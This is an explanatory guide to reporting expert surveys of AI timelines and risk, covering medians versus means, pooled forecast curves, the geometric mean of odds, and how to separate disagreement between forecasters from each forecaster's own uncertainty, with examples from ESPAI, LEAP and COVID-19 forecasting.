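# How to report expert forecasts of AI capabilities: aggregates, spread and minimum respondent counts

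## What a published AI forecast contains, and four ways it can be falsely precise

An expert forecast of AI capabilities is an estimate, by someone who builds or studies AI, of what AI systems will be able to do and when. Research groups collect these estimates through surveys and standing panels, often from hundreds or thousands of people, and publish a few numbers computed from them, such as a year, a percentage, or a test score. Most readers see only those numbers. How much they can learn about the original answers depends on which aggregate the publisher prints (one number or one distribution computed from many answers), whether it shows how far apart the answers were, how many respondents it requires before printing anything, and how many digits it keeps.

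### Three kinds of question, three kinds of answer

Some forecasts give the probability of an event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for instance, the median expert gave a 62% probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Other forecasts give a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by a given date, or give the year in which a capability will arrive.

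One survey from April and May 2026 had all three. Part of it concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The quantity question was about a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the software tasks AI models can complete, in human working time. The median expert predicted that the longest task a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 would take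 a human 3.4 hours.

The year in that set depends on the probability. Someone with exactly these beliefs would give AGI even odds only once the conditional curve reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which happens between 2050 and 2065. The statement "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition and so gives a date that is too early.

Answers also come in three forms. A point estimate is a single number with no statement of uncertainty. A set of percentiles gives a few points on the forecaster's probability distribution, such as the years by which they think an event has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening. A full distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome. In the 2026 survey, respondents divided 100% among the levels of a scale of technological impact; experts on average put 35% on "technology of the century", the level of electricity, by 2040. For a yes-or-no event,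 one percentage is a full distribution because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no", whereas a single year given as a forecast is only a point estimate.

AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes two ways of asking when an AI capability will arrive. Survey organisers can fix a probability and ask for the year, or fix a year and ask for the probability. Either way, the respondent supplies points on a curve, and someone else later decides which point goes in the headline.

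### Who publishes these forecasts

AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has had four waves since 2016. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The newest wave dates from December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, lists 19,874 invitations for this wave, 2,052 replies, and 1,580 respondents left after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. ESPAI asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply. Although the two sound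 similar, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL only by 2098.

The 2026 answers above come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. FRI also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Not everyone answers every time. *Wave 2* (FRI, 2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

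AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, runs a yearly survey about the year ahead. The survey reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) had 421 respondents, who forecast benchmark scores and answered yes-or-no questions about the risk ratings that OpenAI would give its own models. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, keeps questions open for years. In 2020, its median date for the first general AI system was 2062 (*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters.

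The smaller samples come from polls that organisations take of their own staff or an event's audience, and from newsroom surveys. The online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25.

These totals can overstate how many people answered a particular question, which is the count that matters to a reader. AI Impacts showed most ESPAI questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, or roughly 140 to 1,390 people in 2023. AI Digest made every question optional.

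### Median, percentile and interquartile range

In this invented example, seven people each name the year by which they think some capability has a 50% chance of having arrived. Their answers are 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040, 2047, 2070 and 2120.

The median is the middle answer, 2040. If the last person had written 2500 instead, the median would stay at 2040, but the mean, currently 2053, would jump. A quarter of the answers lie below the 25th percentile and three quarters lie below the 75th. The interquartile range (IQR) runs between these two percentiles and holds the middle half of the answers. In a list of seven, one common convention takes the second and sixth answers, 2031 and 2070, as the percentiles. Another interpolates between neighbouring answers and gives 2032.5 and 2058.5. The choice hardly matters with thousands of answers, but with seven it shifts the upper end of the IQR by more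 than eleven years.

The percentiles so far describe a group's answers, but percentiles can also describe one person's belief. The forecaster who answered 2040 may see a 25% chance by 2032 and a 75% chance by 2065, and that range is their within-forecaster uncertainty. The range from 2031 to 2070 is disagreement, the spread between different forecasters' central estimates. Neither range can be used in place of the other, because all seven forecasters could have answered 2040, giving an IQR of zero, while each was unsure by decades.

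### Four faults under one name

False precision means that a report implies more certainty than the experts' answers, or the evidence behind them, can support. People use the term for at least four faults, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

**Too many digits.** Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI already exists. That is 23 of 103 people, and the 3.9% who thought AGI impossible are four people. One respondent more or less moves either figure by about one percentage point, so the decimal is almost meaningless as a statement about researchers in general, though it is correct for these 103. The interview study avoids the problem by reporting a count: 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Dates can also be too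 precise. Metaculus gave a specific month, October 2032, for an event whose median date had moved by about thirty years since 2020. The usual fix is rounding, which removes unsupported digits but does not reduce the underlying uncertainty.

**One number in place of each forecaster's own uncertainty.** *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, is named after a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the mode of lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, the year he thought most likely, while his median for the scenario's "intelligence explosion" had already moved to 2028. The median can fall later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The Guardian, the Washington Post and other papers later reported that the group had pushed its forecast back. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*,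 the group complained that these reports compared the old mode with a new median, so part of the reported delay was a change of statistic. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

The fix is to ask experts for percentiles and publish them. LEAP does this for quantities and years. Its median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, and the median answer for the 25th percentile was 9%. Readers who see both numbers can tell that the typical expert would not be very surprised if the share turned out to be 9%.

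**A single number can hide disagreement.** Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines about the 2023 ESPAI results all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That 5% was a median. On one version of the question, which covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave far larger numbers. In the December 2024 wave, Portfolio reports, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The median expert in LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

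Publishing the spread, most often as an IQR, fixes this, but readers easily misread the band. Murphy and colleagues warn that the bands of experts' medians in their charts "are not confidence intervals". A band that contains the middle half of the experts' medians does not necessarily have a 50% chance of containing the outcome. It also omits each expert's own uncertainty. Where LEAP let forecasters express that uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to it and 51% to disagreement between forecasters, so a report that shows only one leaves out about half the variation.

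**Few or unrepresentative answers presented as a profession's view.** The 103 people in the Cybernews survey became "researchers" in Playtech's headline and "les chercheurs" in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, though both outlets gave the number just below those words. A respondent threshold, a rule that an aggregate appears only if at least a stated number of people answered, guards against small samples but not against unrepresentative ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience of a talk at Harvard with the ESPAI respondents on nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment. The median was about 50% in the audience and 5% among 1,321 AI researchers. Slightly different wording, multiple-choice answers and a gap of more than two years account for some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to come,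 and a larger audience of such people would presumably have answered much the same.

ESPAI has a milder form of the problem. About 10% of the invited researchers replied in the latest wave, and ESPAI says it probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Requiring a minimum number of respondents would not correct this, but it helps to state plainly whom the organisers invited and who answered.

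A forecast can avoid all four kinds of false precision and still be wrong. AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents, enough for most purposes, and Binksmith and colleagues published the distribution of their answers. But the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was out of date before 2024 ended, when OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 24%. Only comparing forecasts with outcomes, through scoring and calibration tests, can expose such errors. Few AGI forecasts have resolved, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

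### A headline with several faults

ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* gives 2047, a figure from the 2023 ESPAI, as the year in which researchers predict AI "will take control" (translated from the headline).

The headline gives a year without a probability, and the respondents' aggregate gave HLMI only a 50% chance by then. The curve behind that figure is very wide, reaching 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110 in the table in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* That width combines disagreement between respondents with each respondent's own uncertainty, and the headline shows neither. "Researchers" means those authors at six publication venues who chose to reply in October 2023. The same survey's question about automating every occupation produced a date of 2116, which newspapers have repeated far less often. The survey did not ask about control, so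 that part of the headline is a misreading rather than a case of false precision.

The article under the headline is better because it gives the 50%, the number of respondents, the month of the survey and the date 2116, and states that the survey does not predict when machines will take over. A headline with the same facts would have to be longer: "AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 20% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110."

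## Turning many answers into one number: medians, means and pooled curves

If every expert gives a single probability, a publisher can report the median. Arrival dates need more processing, because each expert gives several points on a curve and the publisher has to build one curve from all of them. Tom Adamczewski examined this process in his re-analysis of the 2023 ESPAI for AI Impacts and found that each step involves a choice, which most readers of the result never see.

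### From three answers to a curve

In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each respondent supplied three points, each pairing a year with a probability.

Among people who gave years, the median answer for when the probability would reach 50% was 20 years away. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The published curve combines both groups, so it averages over a 20-year gap caused by the wording of the question.

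The main reason for fitting a curve to each person's answers is that years and percentages can't be averaged together. The curve is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), and its height at 2050 is the probability that the milestone arrives by 2050. ESPAI's organisers used the gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with two adjustable parameters. Two parameters are enough to match two points exactly, but usually not three, so for each person the organisers chose the gamma curve with the smallest squared error in probability across the three points.

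Fitting a curve to a respondent's answers sometimes distorted them badly. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The curve thus reduced the chance that the event would take longer than 150 years from 10% to 0.02%, a factor of about 500, though the miss is small in squared error because it is less than ten percentage points. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Respondents typed numbers into text fields and never saw their curves, so they had no chance to object.

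He then replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and separately tried log loss, a measure of fit that heavily penalises errors near 0% and 100%. Neither change moved the combined curve much. He says he does not fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

How the curves are combined matters more than how they are fitted. One option is to pick a year and average the probabilities that all the curves give for it. For n respondents, where Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, the combined curve is

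F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

On a graph, this means averaging the curves vertically. The result is the pooled distribution, a mixture of everyone's individual distributions that statisticians also call a linear opinion pool. ESPAI used this method.

The alternative is to pick a probability and average the years in which the curves reach it. If Tᵢ(p) is the year in which respondent i's curve reaches probability p, then

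T(p) = [T₁(p) + T₂(p) + … + Tₙ(p)] / n

This is averaging in the horizontal direction, also known as quantile averaging or the Vincent average.

The two methods can give different results even with two people. Suppose Ana gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2050 and reaches 50% in 2035, while Ben gives it a 30% chance by 2050 and reaches 50% in 2070. The vertical method averages their probabilities for 2050, which gives 60%, so the pooled forecast reaches 50% before 2050. The horizontal method averages the years in which they reach 50%, which gives 2052.5.

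Epidemiologists face the same choice when they combine disease models. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, illustrate it with two bell-shaped forecasts of case numbers, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the other centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Horizontal averaging gives a single bell centred on 110, with a standard deviation of 7.5. Vertical averaging gives a curve with the same mean but two humps and a standard deviation of about 12.7, because the distance between the forecasts is included in the uncertainty.

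Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between horizontal and vertical averaging should depend on why the forecasts differ. If the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same distribution, horizontal averaging cancels the differences, which are like sampling error. If they describe different ways the future could go, vertical averaging keeps the differences, which are real uncertainty. Much of the disagreement about AI seems to be of this second kind. For example, some experts think that present methods will lead to HLMI and others think they will stall, so their forecasts are not noisy estimates of a single date in between.

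Even if every forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, vertical averaging produces a miscalibrated pooled curve unless all their curves are identical. The pooled curve tends to be too wide. The extra width can help when forecasters are overconfident.

The horizontal mean is hardly usable for ESPAI because answers can't be earlier than the survey date but can be arbitrarily late. In the raw 2023 answers, the mean number of years to a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, while the median was 20. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

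### Why the median gives one curve

The median, unlike the mean, gives the same pooled curve whether it is taken over the probabilities for each year or over the years in which the curves reach each probability. Suppose there is an odd number of steadily rising curves and their median probability for 2050 is 40%. At least half of the curves have reached 40% by 2050, so at least half of the 40% years are 2050 or earlier. At least half of the curves are also at or below 40% in 2050, so at least half of the 40% years are 2050 or later. The median 40% year is therefore 2050.

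Adamczewski relied on this equality and suspected it was a theorem, but had no proof. It can fail for an even number of curves, because the median is then usually defined as the average of the two middle values. With only Ana and Ben, the median is the mean, so the two directions disagree as before. With hundreds of respondents, the discrepancy is usually negligible.

### The geometric mean of odds

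When experts give probabilities for a yes-or-no event, there is a third common aggregate besides the median and the arithmetic mean. It starts by turning each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. It then takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back to a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = O / (1 + O)

Adamczewski shows the effect with two pairs of forecasts. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%. If a third forecaster answers 5%, the median is 5% in both cases.

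The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers, which is desirable only to the extent that one trusts those answers. Someone who answers 0.1% is giving odds of 999 to 1 against, a far stronger claim than 99 to 1. Such an answer probably reflects information if the respondent considered it carefully, but a careless answer of 0.1% has the same influence on the aggregate. A single answer of 0% makes the aggregate zero however many respondents disagree, and if another respondent answers 100%, the aggregate is undefined.

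Many ESPAI respondents answer 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean of odds directly. He tried winsorising, which replaces every answer beyond some limit with the limit itself. The arithmetic mean of the ESPAI curves resembled a geometric mean of odds with limits of roughly 10% and 90%. In effect, the arithmetic mean treats a forecast of 1% much like a forecast of 10%, which is strange in a survey that asks respondents for their own 10% and 90% points. But he did not recommend the winsorised version for a headline either, because the result depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limits.

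The forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds by default, partly because it fits with Bayesian updating. Say two forecasters give 10% and 50%, and then both see evidence that triples the odds. Their forecasts rise to 25% and 75%, and the geometric mean of odds rises from 25% to 50%, the same result as tripling the odds of the original aggregate. The arithmetic mean rises from 30% to 50%, whereas tripling the odds of a 30% forecast would give 56%. For a yes-or-no event, the median of an odd number of forecasts also has this property, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, although the post says that only the geometric mean of odds has it.

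The same post recommends the arithmetic mean when forecasts rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, for example that AI will grow out of today's language-model methods or that it will come from emulated brains. This matches Howerton and colleagues' advice about alternative futures.

### Different errors, different best numbers

The median is the best single number if being ten years off is ten times as bad as being one year off, because it minimises the expected absolute error. The mean is best if being ten years off is a hundred times as bad, because it minimises the expected squared error.

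The seven invented answers from earlier (2029, 2031, 2034, 2040, 2047, 2070 and 2120) have a median of 2040 and a mean of 2053. Their distances from the median add up to 143 years, and their distances from the mean add up to 168. If the distances are squared before they are added, the mean has the smaller total, at 6,404 compared with 7,587 for the median. Most of both totals comes from the 2120 answer. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so moving a little closer to one distant answer can lower the total even if it means moving away from several nearby ones.

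The standard score for percentile forecasts contains the same link. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compare a forecast q at probability level τ with the outcome y through the expression

2 × (1[y ≤ q] − τ) × (q − y)

where 1[y ≤ q] equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this reduces to the distance between q and y, so it grades a forecaster's median by its absolute error.

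A planner who wants the best guess of the arrival date, rather than the number closest to the experts' answers, should apply these rules to the pooled distribution, which also includes each expert's own uncertainty. That distribution may still have no mean, because many experts leave some chance that the milestone never arrives.

Absolute error is a poor guide to which number to report for a yes-or-no event. The outcome counts as either 0 or 1, so whenever the probability is below 50%, reporting 0 gives the smallest expected absolute error. A report that minimized this error would list a 16% risk of catastrophe as zero. Expected squared error is smallest when the reported number equals the probability. If a reader considers every expert equally likely to be right, the overall probability of the event is the arithmetic mean of their answers.

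### How much the choice changes real results

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported medians and means side by side for their 2012–2013 survey of 170 respondents. They defined high-level machine intelligence less strictly than ESPAI does, as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the 2023 median and mean for ESPAI's question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and Portfolio reports both for the December 2024 wave.

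| Question | Median | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2040 | 2081 | Müller and Bostrom |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2075 | 2183 | Müller and Bostrom |
| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | 75% | 62% | Müller and Bostrom |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years, 2023 | 10% | 24.7% | AI Impacts |
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | Kauk |
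| The same, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | Portfolio |

The 41-year gap in the top row comes from a few very late answers, since respondents could choose any year up to 5000. They could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both columns. A mean can't include "never", but a median can if "never" is ranked after every year. For the 90% question, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never". Ranking them last would put the median at about the 60th percentile of the people who named a year, which is later than 2075.

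The choice of aggregate can change which group looks more optimistic. The survey included participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and, separately, the 100 most cited authors in AI. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 for the conference participants and 2050 for the top authors, but the mean was 2073 for the conference participants and 2072 for the top authors.

For the 2023 ESPAI, Adamczewski's preferred curve, which uses the median, reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. The median explains only part of the 26-year shift in the 50% date, because he also merged the HLMI answers with the much later FAOL answers. The merger cannot explain why the 80% date moved earlier, but the median can, because the median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it for HLMI, FAOL and all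 four individual occupations he plotted. This shape makes the forecast look more certain.

This happens because the answers are skewed in opposite directions for early and distant years. For early years, most respondents give very low probabilities and a minority gives high ones, which raises the mean above the median. For distant years, most are nearly certain that the milestone will have arrived, and a sceptical minority pulls the mean below the median. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, many respondents cluster near 0% and many others near 100%. The mean then falls between the clusters, at a probability few people hold, while the median can move from one cluster towards the other if a fairly small number of respondents cross the middle.

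Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same curve in both directions. He also notes that the phrase "the median expert thinks" in his suggested summary is a simplification. No expert answered a question about 2048 or 2103, and the person in the middle of the ranking for one year may not be in the middle for another.

### What the median leaves out

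A median does not reflect how high the answers above it are. In the 2023 risk figures, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. At least half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, and the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The median would still have been 5% if everyone in that upper half had answered 99%.

A wide gap between the mean and the median is a sign that the answers are skewed. Kauk found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. He also asked 241 language models the same question. Their answers were much closer together, with a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, so the choice between the two hardly mattered.

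Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe has good reason to prefer the arithmetic mean. If six experts put the risk at 1% and four put it at 50%, the median is 1%, the geometric mean of odds gives about 6%, and the arithmetic mean is 20.6%. A government that follows the median acts as though all ten experts had said 1%, so it ignores the four higher estimates even if it has no reason to think them wrong.

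The objection to the mean is that a few respondents can shift it. If one respondent in a hundred switches from 0% to 100%, the mean rises by a full percentage point, while the median will probably stay the same. But medians can also be unstable when many people choose the same few round numbers. Between the 2023 and 2024 waves, the median risk doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two points. On the three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have dropped below 10% if slightly more than one respondent in a hundred had answered below 10% instead. A report that researchers' risk estimate had doubled would be true only of the median. Printing both figures avoids this problem and takes very little space. The Czech technology site SMARTmania did this in one sentence of *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník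 velkých AI laboratoří*.

Medians also may not add up to 100% when experts divide 100% among mutually exclusive outcomes. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents divided 100% among five options for how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run, from extremely good to extremely bad. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists median answers of 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%. The means, 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, add up to 100%, as they must when each person's answers do. The shortfall can be larger. If three experts each put 80% on a different one of three outcomes and 10% on each of the other two, every median is 10% and the total is 30%.

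Multiplying the five ESPAI medians by a common factor would make them total 100%, but "extremely good" would then be 13%, still far from its mean of 23%, because the high probabilities some people gave it would still have little effect. Müller and Bostrom used medians as their main figures for dates but means for questions like ESPAI's. LEAP also reports an average when its experts split 100% among scenarios. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that AI in 2030 most resembles the "rapid" progress scenario.

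### Tests on questions with known answers

COVID-19 forecasts let researchers check, week after week, which methods of combining forecasts came closest to the truth. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected many modelling teams' forecasts of deaths, and later of cases, up to four weeks ahead. Each forecast consisted of 7 or 23 percentiles. The Hub first averaged each percentile across the teams, then switched to taking the median in July 2020.

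Ray and colleagues, whose experiments informed the switch, give two reasons for preferring a simple method that outliers can't easily distort. Teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or anomalies in the data. Some teams also went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, so past accuracy was an unreliable basis for weights. They conclude that an equally weighted median is a good choice under such conditions, and that weighting by past performance can help where some forecasters have a stable record. The Hub adopted a weighted method for its death forecasts in November 2021.

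European studies also support using the median, with one reservation. In a Polish example from *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, one of six models predicted a resurgence of deaths, which noticeably raised the mean forecast but had less effect on the median. However, the same study warns that a median of a few very different forecasts can produce a badly shaped distribution. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the organisers had named the median as their main method in the study protocol, which guarded against picking whichever aggregate looked best afterwards. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* also used real data from the first year of the pandemic, on which the median ranked best on three of four accuracy measures.

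*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* covers three US influenza seasons from 2022 to 2025. In each season, at least one weighted method beat the plain median on average. The best method varied by season, region and accuracy measure, so a forecaster would not have known in advance which one to choose.

Most of these forecasts came from computer models. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, people made the predictions, and the researchers combined them using the median because of the hubs' experience. Before doing so, they removed obvious mistakes, such as forecasts of zero everywhere. This step would help an arithmetic mean even more.

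The ranking of methods is different for yes-or-no questions. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* mentions two large evaluations, and in both the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median. A 1978 experiment found little difference between the geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean, perhaps because its probabilities lay in a range where the two are nearly equal. These results do not contradict the COVID-19 findings, since probabilities from people who follow a question are a different kind of data from weekly death counts with occasional software errors. The post recommends the median when a set of forecasts contains badly calibrated outliers that nobody can remove.

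Metaculus data also show that such contests can mislead. For a while, the geometric mean of the probabilities, not the odds, performed best on its resolved questions. This formula is inconsistent because its results for "yes" and "no" don't add up to 100%. Forecasts of 1% and 30% give about 5.5% for "yes", and the matching forecasts of 99% and 70% give about 83.2% for "no". It did well because it pulls every forecast towards "no", and Metaculus forecasters had been too ready to predict "yes". When the author swapped "yes" and "no" on 860 resolved questions, its performance fell markedly. In a later rerun it no longer beat the geometric mean of odds even with the original wording, and the author withdrew the recommendation.

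The post adds that the choice of weights seems to matter much more than the choice of formula, and that giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records has worked in at least some cases. AI surveys can seldom use these weights, because their respondents mostly answer at the same time and few have a record of resolved long-range forecasts.

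## Reporting spread: disagreement between forecasters and doubt within each

After choosing a median or a mean, a publisher has to decide what to report beside it. The pooled distribution combines disagreement between forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty, and a little algebra is enough to calculate how much each contributes.

### Splitting the variance of the pool

Drawing an outcome x from the pooled distribution takes two steps: pick one of the n forecasters at random, then draw x from that person's distribution. Suppose forecaster i's distribution has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and write μ for the average of the means, which is also the mean of the pool. If x comes from forecaster i, its distance from the pool's mean has two parts:

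x − μ = (x − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ)

The variance is the expected square of this distance. Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − μᵢ)², whose expected value is σᵢ², and (μᵢ − μ)², which is a fixed number. It also gives a cross term, 2(x − μᵢ)(μᵢ − μ), but that has an expected value of zero because x − μᵢ averages to zero. Forecaster i therefore contributes σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)², and averaging over all the forecasters gives

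Var(x) = [σ₁² + … + σₙ²] / n + [(μ₁ − μ)² + … + (μₙ − μ)²] / n

The variance of the pool is the mean of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2024) calls these parts "average uncertainty" and "disagreement", and shows that similar splits exist for many other measures of uncertainty, including measures for discrete outcomes.

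Three hypothetical forecasters predict a benchmark score. Their distributions have means of 20, 40 and 60, and each has a standard deviation of 10, so each has a variance of 100. The means lie 20, 0 and 20 points from their average of 40, so the variance of the means is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or about 267. The variance of the pooled distribution is the sum of the two, about 367, and disagreement between the forecasters accounts for 73% of it.

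Standard deviations don't add up in this way. The pool's standard deviation is about 19, while those of the two parts are 10 and about 16. Researchers therefore state the shares in terms of variance. Because variance squares distances, the shares are sensitive to how far apart the forecasters are. If the outer forecasters moved to 30 and 50, halving their distance from the middle, disagreement would fall from 267 to 67 and its share from 73% to 40%.

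### How FRI measures both parts

For most quantities, FRI asks the LEAP panel for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Respondents see background information, past data and the rules for resolving the question, then type their numbers or drag points on a chart. Murphy and colleagues drop a forecast if its percentiles are out of order, and they move impossible values to the nearest possible one. For instance, they raised forecasts below 19% for the best FrontierMath score in 2030 to 19%, because a model had already scored that. Such corrections affected fewer than 1% of the answers.

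The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three percentiles. They use a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit, such as dollars invested. They mix the curves into a pooled distribution, using weights that bring the panel closer to the population of experts FRI wanted to represent. The variance formula gives LEAP's overall split of 49% within forecasters and 51% between them.

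The two-digit figures depend on the family of curves assumed for each person's forecast. Half of each person's probability lies below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, and their three answers contain no information about how far out it extends, so the assumed curve determines the tails. The tails have a large effect on the variance because outcomes are weighted by their squared distance from the mean. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails, and in their summary they say only that each part accounts for "roughly half".

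The shares also vary by question and horizon. For the percentage of US work hours assisted by generative AI, the standard deviation of the pool was 5.7 points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030, while the within-forecaster share of the variance fell from 65% to 53%. These figures imply that the variance within forecasters grew about twelvefold and the variance between them about twentyfold, so individual uncertainty grew a lot, but disagreement grew more.

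### Three ranges for one drug question

LEAP forecasters estimated what share of the 2040 sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. "Recently approved" means approved in the year before, and "AI-discovered" means that developers made significant use of AI in ways that would probably have been impossible before 2023. The median forecast was 25%, and Murphy and colleagues report three ranges with it.

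| Range | How FRI computes it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | IQR of the experts' medians | Disagreement |
| 10% to 43% | Median of the 25th percentiles to median of the 75th percentiles | A typical expert's own uncertainty |
| 8.4% to 53.8% | IQR of the pooled distribution | Both together |

The range from 10% to 50% means that a quarter of the experts gave a median of 10% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more.

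The range from 10% to 43% comes closest to showing a typical expert's own doubt, but its two ends can come from different people, so it may not match any one person's answers. Suppose three experts have middle ranges of 5–15%, 10–60% and 30–40%. The median lower end is 10% and the median upper end is 40%, which suggests a typical width of 30 points, although two of the three experts gave ranges 10 points wide. Murphy and colleagues plan to report the gap between each forecaster's percentiles in future work, which would solve this problem.

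The pooled range, 8.4% to 53.8%, has a 50% chance of containing an outcome drawn from the fitted curve of a randomly chosen expert. On this question, disagreement between forecasters makes up 52% of the pooled variance and uncertainty within each forecaster's curve makes up 48%.

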